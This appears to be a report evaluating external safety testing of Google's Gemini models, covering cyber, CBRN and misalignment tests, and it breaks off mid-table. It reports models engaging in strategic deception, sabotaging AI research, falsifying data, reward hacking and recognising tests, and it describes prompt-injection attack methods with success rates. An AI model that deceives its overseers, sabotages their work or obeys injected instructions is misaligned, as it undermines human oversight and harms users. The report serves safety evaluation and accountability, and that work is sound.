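Google says outside findings "informed the CCL determination" for Gemini 3 Pro, and that it judged the model acceptable to deploy based on both internal and external results. This is more explicit than its OECD filing seven months earlier, where Google said only that it "may" use additional outside evaluators when it needed another signal of how close a model was to a CCL. Google does not explain how much weight the outside results carried, and it made the final launch decision through its internal processes.

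Google also checked whether the outside findings, particularly the capabilities the testers had identified, were consistent with its own results. Agreement between groups using different methods is useful, but disagreement would be more useful because it would suggest that one side had missed something. Google gives no rule for resolving disagreements. It also considered whether the outside tests had exposed weaknesses in its risk assessment, and concluded that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". That conclusion is generous where the outside tests covered areas that Google's did not, because there was no internal result for them to confirm.

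One finding about Gemini 3 Pro shows how the work was divided between outside testers and Google. The testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts reviewed the evaluations and, relying partly on Google's own tests, concluded that this deception might affect users in rare situations but was very unlikely to cause severe harm. Their reason was that the model was not good enough at avoiding oversight or understanding its own circumstances.

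### How independent the testers were

Google chose the groups, paid at least some of them, rated the severity of their findings, and summarised those findings for the public.

Payment is the least troubling of these. The EU's code of practice on AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators in most cases. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow security rules, and the company must give them enough access, information, time and resources. The summary includes no rule against developers paying evaluators. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and paying testers for their time gives them no direct reason to prefer one result.

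Google's power to choose the testers is a greater concern, particularly when it also pays them. A group that hopes to test the next Gemini model has a reason to stay on good terms with Google, and Google can stop inviting a group without explaining why. These documents contain no evidence that any tester softened a finding, and the result on deception suggests that testers do report unwelcome findings.

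Pooled funding would make researchers less dependent on a single company, because those with several backers have less to lose by displeasing one of them. Google helped create an AI Safety Fund, initially worth $10 million, for independent researchers who study and evaluate advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Google, helped pay for the laboratory trial that Google considered when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, so that trial still involved industry money.

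Control over the summary matters most to an outside reader because Google's testers, unlike financial auditors, do not sign a public opinion. OpenAI also writes its own summaries and has the final say over them, but the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI shows them to the testers before release so they can check the facts. OpenAI and Anthropic also let testers publish their own findings under certain conditions. The institute records neither arrangement for Google. Letting testers check the summary would take Google little effort and would not require it to release any dangerous detail.

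There are still good reasons for much of the arrangement. Only the developer can give anyone access to a model before its release, so some cooperation is unavoidable. Payment lets groups, including civil society organisations that might not otherwise be able to afford it, assign people to the work full-time. Raw transcripts are more useful than summaries to the people who have to fix a fault, because the transcripts help them reproduce it. The outside groups also did work that Google had not done itself, such as the open-ended testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro for chemical risks.

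If outside groups give Google their raw data, however, developers could train later models to handle the prompts in it, and the same test would then reveal less. Google keeps the questions in its own assurance evaluations from the model's developers for this reason, but does not describe a similar barrier for the outside groups' prompts. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google neither logs nor keeps what testers enter, and that testers share their prompts and the model's responses where they have agreed to. A group can therefore keep its test secret, provided it is free to refuse to share it.

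In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot of "double-blind" evaluations that would enforce this secrecy technically. The test and the model run in a sealed computing environment, where Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Cryptographic evidence lets both sides verify that their material stayed private. An evaluator could then reuse a test on successive models with less risk that Google had trained on it. But Google's experts could no longer read the prompts and rate the answers, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless the evaluator shared them. The evaluator would therefore have to do more of the work of judging severity.

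## Outside tests of autonomy, deception and sabotage

Outside groups mostly tested whether Gemini could help a person do harm. Some also tested whether the model itself might act against the wishes of the people running it, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. Google has published findings from this second kind of test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

### From replication to scheming

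For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google called this area autonomous replication, or self-copying, and published no outside findings. In Google's own tests, agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, did not come close to succeeding on most tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves. The quoted passage on Gemini 1.5 does not mention replication, and Google describes no outside test of replication for 2.5 Pro or 3 Pro.

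By Gemini 2.5 Pro, the heading was "autonomous systems risks" and the tests were about scheming. Google DeepMind defines scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned objectives, which are aims the developer did not intend. Google has named Apollo Research among its testers. Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists three conditions that make scheming possible: the model has goals its developer did not intend, it pursues them consistently across many situations, and it knows enough about its own situation to act on that knowledge. Deception is broader, since a model can mislead a user about one task without any lasting goal. Sabotage means deliberately damaging work or systems, openly or in secret.

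For Gemini 3 Pro, Google reported tests for sabotage of AI research under machine learning research and development, and separate tests for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals under misalignment.

The shift from replication to scheming makes the results harder to interpret. Replication depends on ability, while scheming also depends on propensity, or how inclined a model is to do it. A model may be able to scheme but rarely try, or it may try often and fail.

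### Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to *Gemini 2.5*, one outside group put the model in situations where it had a goal that required deception, scheming or sabotage. The group tested three things:

- strategic deception, or whether the model would deceive a user or developer about what it had done
- reasoning about scheming, in situations where scheming would be an effective strategy
- sabotage, or whether the model could compromise other language models through overt actions.

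Because the sabotage was overt, that test measured the ability to do damage but not the ability to hide it.

The group suggested that 2.5 Pro was about as capable of scheming as the other models it had evaluated. It judged that the model was not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed, but thought minor harms such as reward hacking were possible. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

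Google does not name the other models or give a rate for any of them, so readers can learn little from "similar". Models at the time varied widely. In May 2025, Apollo reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. A month earlier, Apollo had found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower on scheming tests than their predecessor, o1.

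The reassurance about catastrophic harm is also limited, because a model can be judged incapable of such harm and still deceive often. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) quotes the advice it gave Anthropic about the early Claude. Apollo considered that model "not sufficiently capable of causing catastrophic harms on rollouts where it is scheming", a rollout being one run through a test. Google's summary of the findings on 2.5 Pro contains the same 13 words. The next sentence of Apollo's advice recommended against deploying Claude at all, because it deceived at such high rates. Apollo later said it was unsure whether this recommendation had been too cautious. Google reports neither a deception rate nor a deployment recommendation for 2.5 Pro.

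The shared wording suggests that Apollo wrote the assessment of 2.5 Pro, though Google's report does not name the group. If so, Apollo's doubts about its own tests apply here too. Its main tests give a model a goal, sometimes with instructions to pursue it above everything else, and record how often the model schemes. Apollo meant these tests to measure ability but now says they mix ability with propensity, so a model that schemes in 70% of runs is not necessarily better at scheming than one that schemes in 30%. A finding of "similar scheming capability" would therefore be less precise than it sounds.

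### Sabotage of AI research by Gemini 3 Pro

AI companies increasingly use their own models in research, including safety research. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that a model that misbehaves in this work could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. Outside testers examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could cause a catastrophe in this way.

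The outside testers found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage involving many steps. They concluded that it was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by acting on its own inside Google. Google's specialists agreed, because the model could not yet reliably carry out complex sabotage from start to finish without intervention.

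Google DeepMind also says the finding is consistent with its internal results. Those it reports in this area come from the RE-Bench research tasks and support the outside finding only indirectly. A model that struggles with research will probably also struggle to sabotage it in elaborate ways, but ruining an experiment can take less skill than doing the research.

Google gives no figures for the increase over earlier models, so readers can't judge how far Gemini 3 Pro was from succeeding consistently at sabotage. Progress at another company suggests it may not have been far. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page, which lists its assessments of other companies' models, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released less than three months after Gemini 3 Pro. Apollo found that the OpenAI model achieved near-perfect scores on tests of research sabotage and outperformed human baselines. The tests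 may have differed from those for Gemini, but the result shows that inconsistent success at sabotage may be reassuring only for a short time.

### Deception by Gemini 3 Pro

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described goals that required deception, scheming or sabotage. In the tests of Gemini 3 Pro for misaligned goals, such behaviour could give the model an advantage. If the model could also finish the task honestly, the later tests were better suited to measuring its propensity for such behaviour, because it had a choice.

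The evaluators examined whether Gemini 3 Pro would deceive users or developers about its actions. They also built scenarios resembling an AI company's internal research and tested whether the model would sabotage that research when nobody was monitoring it. Google summarises the result as a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", but does not describe the circumstances or say how often the model deceived anyone. It gives no separate result for the unmonitored research scenarios, so readers know little about how inclined the model is to sabotage research, although they know something about its ability to do so.

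Apollo's finding on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model released on the same day, is more informative. Apollo reported that the model sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks, broke rules or denied what it had done, but was probably not capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. That summary has no rates either, but customers can tell from it what to check for.

### What testers have published themselves

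In early August 2026, Apollo Research listed 16 assessments of new models or groups of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. None covered a Gemini model, though Apollo has published some research that includes Gemini.

In June 2025, Apollo Research compared newer Google models with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and made similar comparisons among Anthropic's models and among OpenAI's. More capable models schemed more on average, but a newer model could be significantly worse on one task and significantly better on another. Apollo published the scheming rates for Google's models only as charts.

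Three months later, Apollo and OpenAI reported covert behaviour in several companies' models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across the models, the behaviour included lying, sabotaging useful work and deliberately underperforming in tests. The researchers put the models in situations where acting covertly would help them reach a goal, but never told them to do so. Apollo's summary gives rates for OpenAI's o3 (13%) and o4-mini (8.7%) before special training, but no rate for Gemini.

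These publications confirm that outside researchers saw covert behaviour in 2.5 Pro. They don't show how common it was in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to provoke it. None of them covers Gemini 3 Pro, so Google's one-sentence summary remains the main public evidence of what outsiders found in that model.

### Why Google considered severe harm very unlikely

Google did not dispute the finding of deception, but argued that Gemini 3 Pro was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness for its deception to cause severe harm.

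The argument starts from earlier work by Google researchers, who identified three main ways a misaligned model could cause severe harm: sabotaging code, research or decisions. They argued that each would require basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Google then tested both abilities. In the stealth challenges, the model must achieve a forbidden aim without arousing suspicion. In the situational awareness challenges, it must reason about its own setup and act on what it learns, for example by noticing that a setting is preventing it from completing a task.

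| Google's internal challenges | Gemini 2.5 Pro, version of 25 March | Gemini 3 Pro, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | 2 of 11 solved | 3 of 11 solved |
| Stealth | 2 of 5 solved | 1 of 4 solved |

Google allowed 50 attempts at each challenge. Gemini 3 Pro improved on two of the situational awareness challenges but did much worse than the 2.5 models on one stealth challenge. Google does not explain the drop. The stealth totals may not be comparable, because Google refers to five stealth challenges in one part of its report and four in another.

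For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google relied only on the model's limited situational awareness. The model had done moderately well at stealth, succeeding in about 44% of attempts at one challenge and 35% at another, which Google compared to human performance. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google relied on weakness in both stealth and situational awareness.

An argument from inability has the advantage of not requiring anyone to trust the model's intentions. If a model cannot avoid detection or carry out a long plan, its willingness to deceive matters less. The outside research sabotage tests also support Google's conclusion, as does Apollo's view in September 2025 that the models it had studied, including 2.5 Pro, were not capable of the most concerning forms of scheming. Their covert behaviour was mostly a reaction to the situation, and Apollo found no evidence that they pursued misaligned goals over the longer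 term on their own initiative.

### From low scores to low risk

Google's conclusion depends first on whether the scores reflect what the model can do. A model could score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google checked for this, partly by reading the model's written reasoning, and found no examples. It also found almost all of this reasoning comprehensible, which makes the check more credible.

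In the same transcripts, however, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one, it considered whether to hold back and decided against it. Recognising a test is a form of situational awareness that doesn't require solving any of the 11 challenges, so the score of 3 out of 11 may understate how much Gemini 3 Pro understood about its circumstances.

Apollo Research found that o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated. If Gemini 3 Pro behaved similarly, the outside tests would have underestimated its propensity to deceive. But the tests could instead have overestimated it if their artificial situations gave the model more reason to deceive than it would have in normal use.

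Even if the scores are accurate, a model needs much less stealth to mislead someone who never checks its work than to mislead a careful overseer. Google's customers decide how closely to supervise a Gemini agent, so a test of the model alone can't show how great the risk is. Google's argument is strongest where monitoring is good, and weaker for the unmonitored research that the outside evaluators simulated.

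The argument also covers only severe harm. Google described the lesser harms that Gemini might cause as an agent as effects on "user experience". That is a mild term for the effects of an agent misreporting its work on a company's accounts or software, which could be costly. Apollo distinguished more clearly between severe and lesser harms when it revised its advice on the early Claude. It still considered the model incapable of causing a catastrophe, but said everyday users were likely to encounter deception and recommended further safety training before release.

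Google had no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk was acceptable, because it considered its methods in this area too new. It had defined CCLs for the relevant abilities and judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached them. But readers can't tell how many more challenges the model would have had to solve for Google to conclude otherwise.

Google DeepMind has also published its argument from inability as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a risk is acceptably low. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found substantial new concerns that affected its scope. They warn that developers who write their own safety cases are open to confirmation bias and conflicting incentives. Google has not made clear whether it used the safety case when it decided to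 release Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's conclusion was probably right for Gemini 3 Pro at release, since both its own tests and the outside sabotage tests supported it. But an argument that relies on models' inability weakens as they improve, so Google needs to know how inclined they are to deceive before they become good at it. That inclination can also change between the version outsiders test and the one released, as Apollo found with Claude Opus 4. The released model schemed about half as often as the early version when researchers did not press it to pursue a goal, but no less often when they did.

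Google DeepMind researchers have since begun measuring propensity more directly. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of whether Gemini, working as a coding agent, takes opportunities to undermine the safeguards used to oversee it. Some tests use simulated environments, and others place such opportunities in code from Google's alignment research.

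## Outside tests of cybersecurity risks

Outside groups have tested Gemini models for cybersecurity risks since the first generation, but neither Google's report on 1.0 nor the quoted passage on 1.5 includes any of the results. In Google's own tests, the 1.0 models could solve some entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning.

Google has published findings from outside cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It summarises them in a few sentences and gives no scores, although it gives detailed scores for its own tests of the same models.

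### Gemini 2.5 Pro: more skill or more speed

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the testers looked for two kinds of help that 2.5 Pro might give an attacker. Capability uplift lets attackers do things they couldn't do without the model, such as writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Throughput uplift lets them do more in the same time. For example, a fraudster who already writes convincing emails might send tailored ones to a thousand companies instead of ten.

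Google DeepMind staff had used the same two terms three months earlier in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025). They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They did not see it giving attackers breakthrough abilities. They also listed a third risk, autonomous systems that create new threats, which Google does not mention in its account of the outside cyber tests.

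The outside tests of 2.5 Pro covered finding and exploiting software flaws, planning attacks, and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). The testers built virtual networks resembling a company's, put realistic flaws in the software and simulated user behaviour. They also tried to reproduce the difficulties of a real attack, such as noisy data, missing information and active defences.

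The outside testers concluded that 2.5 Pro was a capable model for cybersecurity tasks and showed a "marked increase in ability" over Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google does not say whether the increase was in skill, speed or both, or which of the four tasks it affected. A comparison with 2.0 Pro, which came between the two, would have shown more clearly how fast the risk was growing.

Google describes the simulated networks in much the same way as Rodriguez and colleagues describe the tests they recommend, including the noisy data and simulated users. Google may have summarised the testers' work in its own vocabulary. But if the testers based their work on Google's framework, their results are less independent of Google's than they appear, even though Google had told them to develop their own methods.

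### Hidden instructions

Outside testers also examined indirect prompt injection, an attack on the model itself through instructions hidden in material it reads. Security testers from a partner agency had already tried prompt injection on Gemini Advanced, but Google published no result.

For 2.5 Pro, the testers looked for weaknesses in function calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, and for gaps between security measures. They also examined which domains produced higher "hijack rates". Comparing rates requires numbers, so the testers presumably had some, but Google reports no results. It says only that it is continuing to develop how it monitors and measures resistance to these attacks.

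Google did publish figures from its own tests, in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email containing hidden instructions to send the user's private information to the attacker. Google used three automated methods to write the instructions and tested the best instructions from each in 500 new conversations. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The figures for 1.5 Pro are calculated from the reductions that *Gemini 2.5* reports.

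| Method | How it improves the hidden instructions | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | A second model rewrites them, using the target's estimated chance of complying | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | Adds random text and keeps whatever raises that chance | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | Searches for persuasive wording, seeing only the target's replies | 87.8% | 30.8% |

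Google had trained the 2.5 models to resist such attacks, and the improvement is large, but two of the three methods still worked more than 60% of the time. Google's test covers only one situation, an email assistant with private data to protect. The outside testers compared several domains, so their results could have shown whether the improvement held elsewhere.

The FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro describes no comparable outside tests. It mentions prompt injection only when describing Google DeepMind's defences, which include software that detects malicious content, the removal of suspicious links, and requests for the user's confirmation. The report may omit such tests because it covers severe risks, and a hijacked assistant usually harms only its own user. The omission is therefore weak evidence that no outsider tested for prompt injection. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called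 Gemini 3 its most secure model to date and named the security company Dreadnode among the model's testers, but gave no prompt-injection result to support the claim.

### Gemini 3 Pro: faster on the simpler tasks

The outside cyber tests of Gemini 3 Pro focused on realistic scenarios in which a model could provide capability uplift. The testers loosely based their tasks on public descriptions of how attackers work, including MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Google DeepMind does not mention throughput uplift in describing the tests, but the clearest finding is that the model was faster than human baselines on certain tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

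How much this helps an attacker depends on what share of the work in an attack those tasks make up. If reverse engineering accounts for a fifth of the work, a model that did it instantly would save at most a fifth. Google defined the relevant CCL for Gemini 2.5 Pro as cutting the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. A model would have to help with nearly every stage of an attack to achieve that.

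Google changed the definition for Gemini 3 Pro to one based on additional expected harm, but it still estimates the cost of each stage of an attack. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked specialists what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate. Outside measurements of the time saved could be used directly in these estimates. Google does not say how much faster the model was, or whether the humans in the comparison were students or professionals.

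The testers also found that the model still did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. This is close to true by definition, and readers can't learn anything from it without knowing how hard the tasks were and how often the model failed.

### Google's own hacking challenges

Google's main evidence on cyber risk comes from its "key skills" benchmark. To design it, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack and looked for the stages hardest for attackers. The benchmark covers four skills: researching a target, making tools, using tools, and staying hidden. In each challenge, the model must obtain a hidden piece of information, usually by breaking into a simulated system.

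An outside company, Pattern Labs, supplied the challenges and kept them private so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Google ran the models on them and decided what the scores meant. The original set had 50 challenges, including two labelled "Strawman", apparently the simplest level. Leaving those out would explain why Google counted 48 in its report on Gemini 2.5.

The table combines scores from Rodriguez and colleagues, the Gemini 2.5 report and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

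| Model | Easy challenges solved | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental version | 4 of 8 | 4 of 28 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to 5 June 2025 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6 of 8 | 17 of 28 | 4 of 12 |

Deep Think solved three more medium challenges than 2.5 Pro but two fewer hard ones. A difference of two challenges is weak evidence about which model is more dangerous, because the sets are so small. Google judged that Deep Think, like 2.5 Pro, had passed the alert threshold for cyber uplift but not reached the CCL.

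For Gemini 3 Pro, Google concentrated on the 12 hard challenges, and the model solved 11. On two of them it found a shortcut the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way, and counted both as solved.

Some of the jump from 6 to 11 may come from better testing conditions. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a web search tool and let it take more steps per attempt, and warns that the scores of different models are not strictly comparable. The number of attempts also matters, because a single success counts as solving the challenge. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving a challenge in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 55% chance of solving the challenge with 40 attempts and a 78% chance with 75.

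Google allowed Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts. It reported 30 to 50 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June but 100 in November, with the same score of 6 out of 12. If 2.5 Pro needed 100 attempts to get that score, Gemini 3 Pro's higher score cannot be the result of more attempts.

Google had expected the first set of challenges to become too easy, so it developed a harder set with the same company. Each challenge in the first set tests a single difficult step, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Each new challenge simulates a whole attack, in which the model might have to research the target, break in, map the network and break into another machine. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the 13 new challenges from start to finish. Largely because of this preliminary result, Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the CCL.

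A score of zero on complete attacks is good evidence that the model could not carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about uplift, which is what the CCL concerns. A model that completed every stage but one would also score zero, yet it would greatly help a human attacker who could do the missing stage. Google does not report how far Gemini 3 Pro got in each challenge.

### What "consistent" can mean without a number

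Google DeepMind's cybersecurity team analysed the outside results for Gemini 3 Pro and found them "consistent with internal evaluations". Google said it had found "similarly high levels of capability" in its own tests of 2.5 Pro.

The outside finding that Gemini 3 Pro was quick at some well-defined tasks and weaker at hard ones would be consistent with a wide range of results on Google's own tests. It would have fitted just as well if the model had solved only 6 of Google's 12 hard challenges, as 2.5 Pro did. It would conflict with Google's results only in an extreme case, such as if the model had failed Google's easy challenges or completed all 13 of the new attacks.

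Outside scores on "hard" tasks are difficult to compare with Google's own, partly because the word "hard" is imprecise. In June 2025, Google reported two scores for 2.5 Pro on challenges it placed at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved 6 of 12 in the key-skills benchmark but only 1 of 13 from Hack the Box, a platform where people practise hacking. Google allowed fewer attempts at the second set, which may account for some of the gap. Still, Google could have called an outside success rate of either 50% or 8% on hard tasks consistent with its own results.

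Google's results for Gemini 3 Pro are even further apart, at 11 of 12 on the first set and 0 of 13 on the second. If the outside testers' hard tasks resembled complete attacks, as the focus on realistic scenarios suggests, their finding supports Google's score of 0. That support would be useful because Google's judgement about the CCL depends on that score. If the tasks were closer to the single steps in the first set, the outside testers may have got weaker performance from the model than Google did. They might have used a setup that was easier to run but less effective, allowed fewer attempts, or chosen harder tasks.

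Google's specialists had more information than Google published, so they may have had good reason to find the results consistent. Readers could check this if Google published the number of outside tasks at each level, the share the model solved and the number of attempts. Google already publishes such figures for its own challenges, and they would be of little use to an attacker.

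## Outside tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Specialists have to assess CBRN risks by reading a model's answers, because nobody can safely try out its instructions for a weapon. They judge whether the answers are correct, whether they add anything to what is already on the web, and how close they would bring someone who followed them to a weapon. CBRN testing has no equivalent to a hacking challenge, which is easy to score because the model either obtains the hidden information or fails to.

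Google regards the knowledge covered by multiple-choice tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a low score is reassuring, but a high one leaves largely open whether a model could help someone cause such harm. By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was scoring higher than any earlier Gemini model on all three outside benchmarks that Google reported, which left more for experts to judge.

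For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's own experts did not grade open-ended answers about chemical risks, so apart from multiple-choice scores, the public evidence on those risks came from the outside testers. This was still the case in August 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. By November, Google's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

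The chemical and biological test was a role-playing exercise. According to *Gemini 2.5*, an outside group had a team of specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics play attackers with a defined mission. The scenario resembled a current threat and set limits on time and resources. The specialists worked together to get the most useful information they could from the model, then used that information to draw up a plan. The plan was graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. Grading both makes sense because a plan can be scientifically sound but beyond the attackers' means.

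The testers found that the model gave detailed information in some scenarios and was often accurate about experiments and problem-solving. But the steps it described were too broad to enable a malicious actor. Google does not publish the grades.

This result is more reassuring because the testers were specialists. If experts working together could not get usable steps from the model, a novice probably could not either. But if the team had produced a good plan, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the plan might have come more from the specialists than from the model. Google does not mention a comparison team that planned the same mission without Gemini.

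An outside group tested radiological and nuclear risks separately. It first asked single questions about every stage of an attack, then held longer conversations on the most dangerous topics. The testers judged the answers on their accuracy, whether someone could act on them, and their potential for peaceful and harmful use. They sometimes also examined summaries of the model's reasoning, which could contain information missing from the final answer. They found the answers accurate but without enough technical detail to act on.

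This test did not measure uplift, which is how much the model's answers add to what a person could find through a web search, although Google's critical capability level for CBRN depends on it. The omission matters little because the answers were too vague to use, but Google would have needed that measurement if they had been usable.

Google's own assessment was slightly more worrying. Google's experts found that some answers in "particular domains" were technically precise and potentially actionable, and that the model might lower barriers at several stages of an attack. Google still judged the model to be below the CCL because this help wasn't consistent or complete. Google doesn't name the domains, so readers can't tell whether its experts disagreed with the outside group about radiological or nuclear risks.

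### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the alert threshold

About six weeks before it released Deep Think, Google considered it unlikely that any model developed before its next regular tests would reach the CBRN CCL. It tested Deep Think in full because the model differed so much from the versions of 2.5 Pro it had already evaluated, and it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL.

In the Deep Think model card, Google DeepMind says it judged that the model had reached the alert threshold mainly because of its general capabilities and a red-teaming exercise with eight internal and seven external experts. The experts estimated how much the model would increase a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but judged that the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.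 Although the exercise included external experts, it was not external safety testing, because Google organised it.

Independent groups also tested Deep Think. In earlier rounds, such groups had found that Gemini models could gather information and outline a strategy, but could not turn it into complete, error-free instructions. In interim results for Deep Think, testers reported better planning and "specific and sometimes actionable technical capability", along with occasional errors and inconsistencies that only an expert would notice.

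Errors like these hinder untrained attackers, who may follow bad advice without realising it, much more than trained ones, who can correct the errors. This protection could also disappear as models become more accurate, even if their safeguards stay the same.

Google released Deep Think before the outside groups had finished testing it, with extra safeguards that included blocking dangerous answers and monitoring use. The groups tested the model without those safeguards. Google published its reasons for concern about the model, but when it later concluded that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, it did not describe the analysis behind this conclusion or give the groups' final results.

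### Gemini 3 Pro and the trained user

For Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers again used scenario-based red teaming to assess chemical and biological risks. They found that the model might save time for users with technical training but had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" for those with less training. Google DeepMind attributes this to answers that lacked detail and added little to public sources.

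That explains why the model was of little use to untrained people, but not why it sometimes made them worse off. Hard-to-spot errors like Deep Think's may be one reason. An untrained person might also spend hours on vague advice that a specialist would dismiss at once.

The difference between the two kinds of user matters because the CCL concerns people with low to medium resources, who may still be well trained. A chemist with little money is a low-resourced actor, and the testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might help such a person. Google's conclusion therefore depends on its claim that saving time is not enough. Its own experts also found that the uplift was mainly time savings, and judged that this would not lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

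This is plausible if the main obstacles are practical. Google pointed out in the Deep Think card that a real attack requires restricted tools, restricted materials and specialised skills, and faster reading provides none of these. But a trained person who saves time can make more attempts. Google does not say how much time the model saved or at which stages.

### A "moderate" rating below the CCL

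In the radiological and nuclear tests, the outside evaluators concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had "moderate malign misuse potential". Their scale had four steps: minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. Google nevertheless found that the model had reached neither the CCL for CBRN nor the alert threshold below it.

Google reconciles these results in one sentence, saying that the answers were not actionable or complete enough to provide "significant uplift". This fits the scale, on which "significant" is one step above "moderate". But it doesn't settle the matter, because the newer CCL definition refers to additional expected harm on a severe scale, not to significant assistance. In its framework, Google DeepMind measures that harm against a world without generative AI.

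Expected harm depends on both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Suppose a model raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The additional expected harm would be 0.005 × 10,000, or 50 deaths per attempt. If enough people tried, the expected harm could be large, even though most people would call half a percentage point a small uplift. A model with a moderate rating could therefore be below or above the CCL. Which side it falls on depends on how Google estimates the probabilities and what it counts as severe, and Google's framework has no numerical threshold for "severe scale". Google acknowledges that its estimates of harm in this area are highly uncertain.

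Outside ratings also have no fixed role in Google's procedure. Google defines alert thresholds for its own early-warning tests, while the framework lists external evaluations among the further evidence to review "as appropriate". Google has published no rule on whether a "significant" rating from the evaluators would have triggered an alert. It also doesn't define the scale's four steps or give earlier models' ratings, so readers can't tell whether "moderate" was an increase.

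Google describes the rating as consistent with its own results, but the summaries differ on one point. Google's red team found the model's nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but with little that was new compared with the web. The outside evaluators, whose finding covers nuclear and radiological risks together, considered the answers insufficiently actionable. Both findings support the conclusion that uplift was low, but for different reasons. A better model could supply any missing detail, though this may add little if the information is already public.

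### The Panoplia trial

All these tests rely on experts to predict what an attacker could do with a model's answers. A laboratory trial can measure directly whether a model helps people do practical work. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google cites preliminary results from such a trial by Panoplia Laboratories, but gives no figures.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the full results the following February in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They worked for Active Site. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, this was Panoplia's new name. The design, the models and one of the funders also match Google's description.

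The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Staff from Google DeepMind and other AI companies also helped with the design and operations. The researchers limited the scope for influence by registering their main measure in advance, writing their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and publishing their code.

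The trial ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers assigned 76 at random to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including the Gemini 2.5 series. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

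Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody could combine them into something dangerous. They gave participants goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
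|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, rate assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% |
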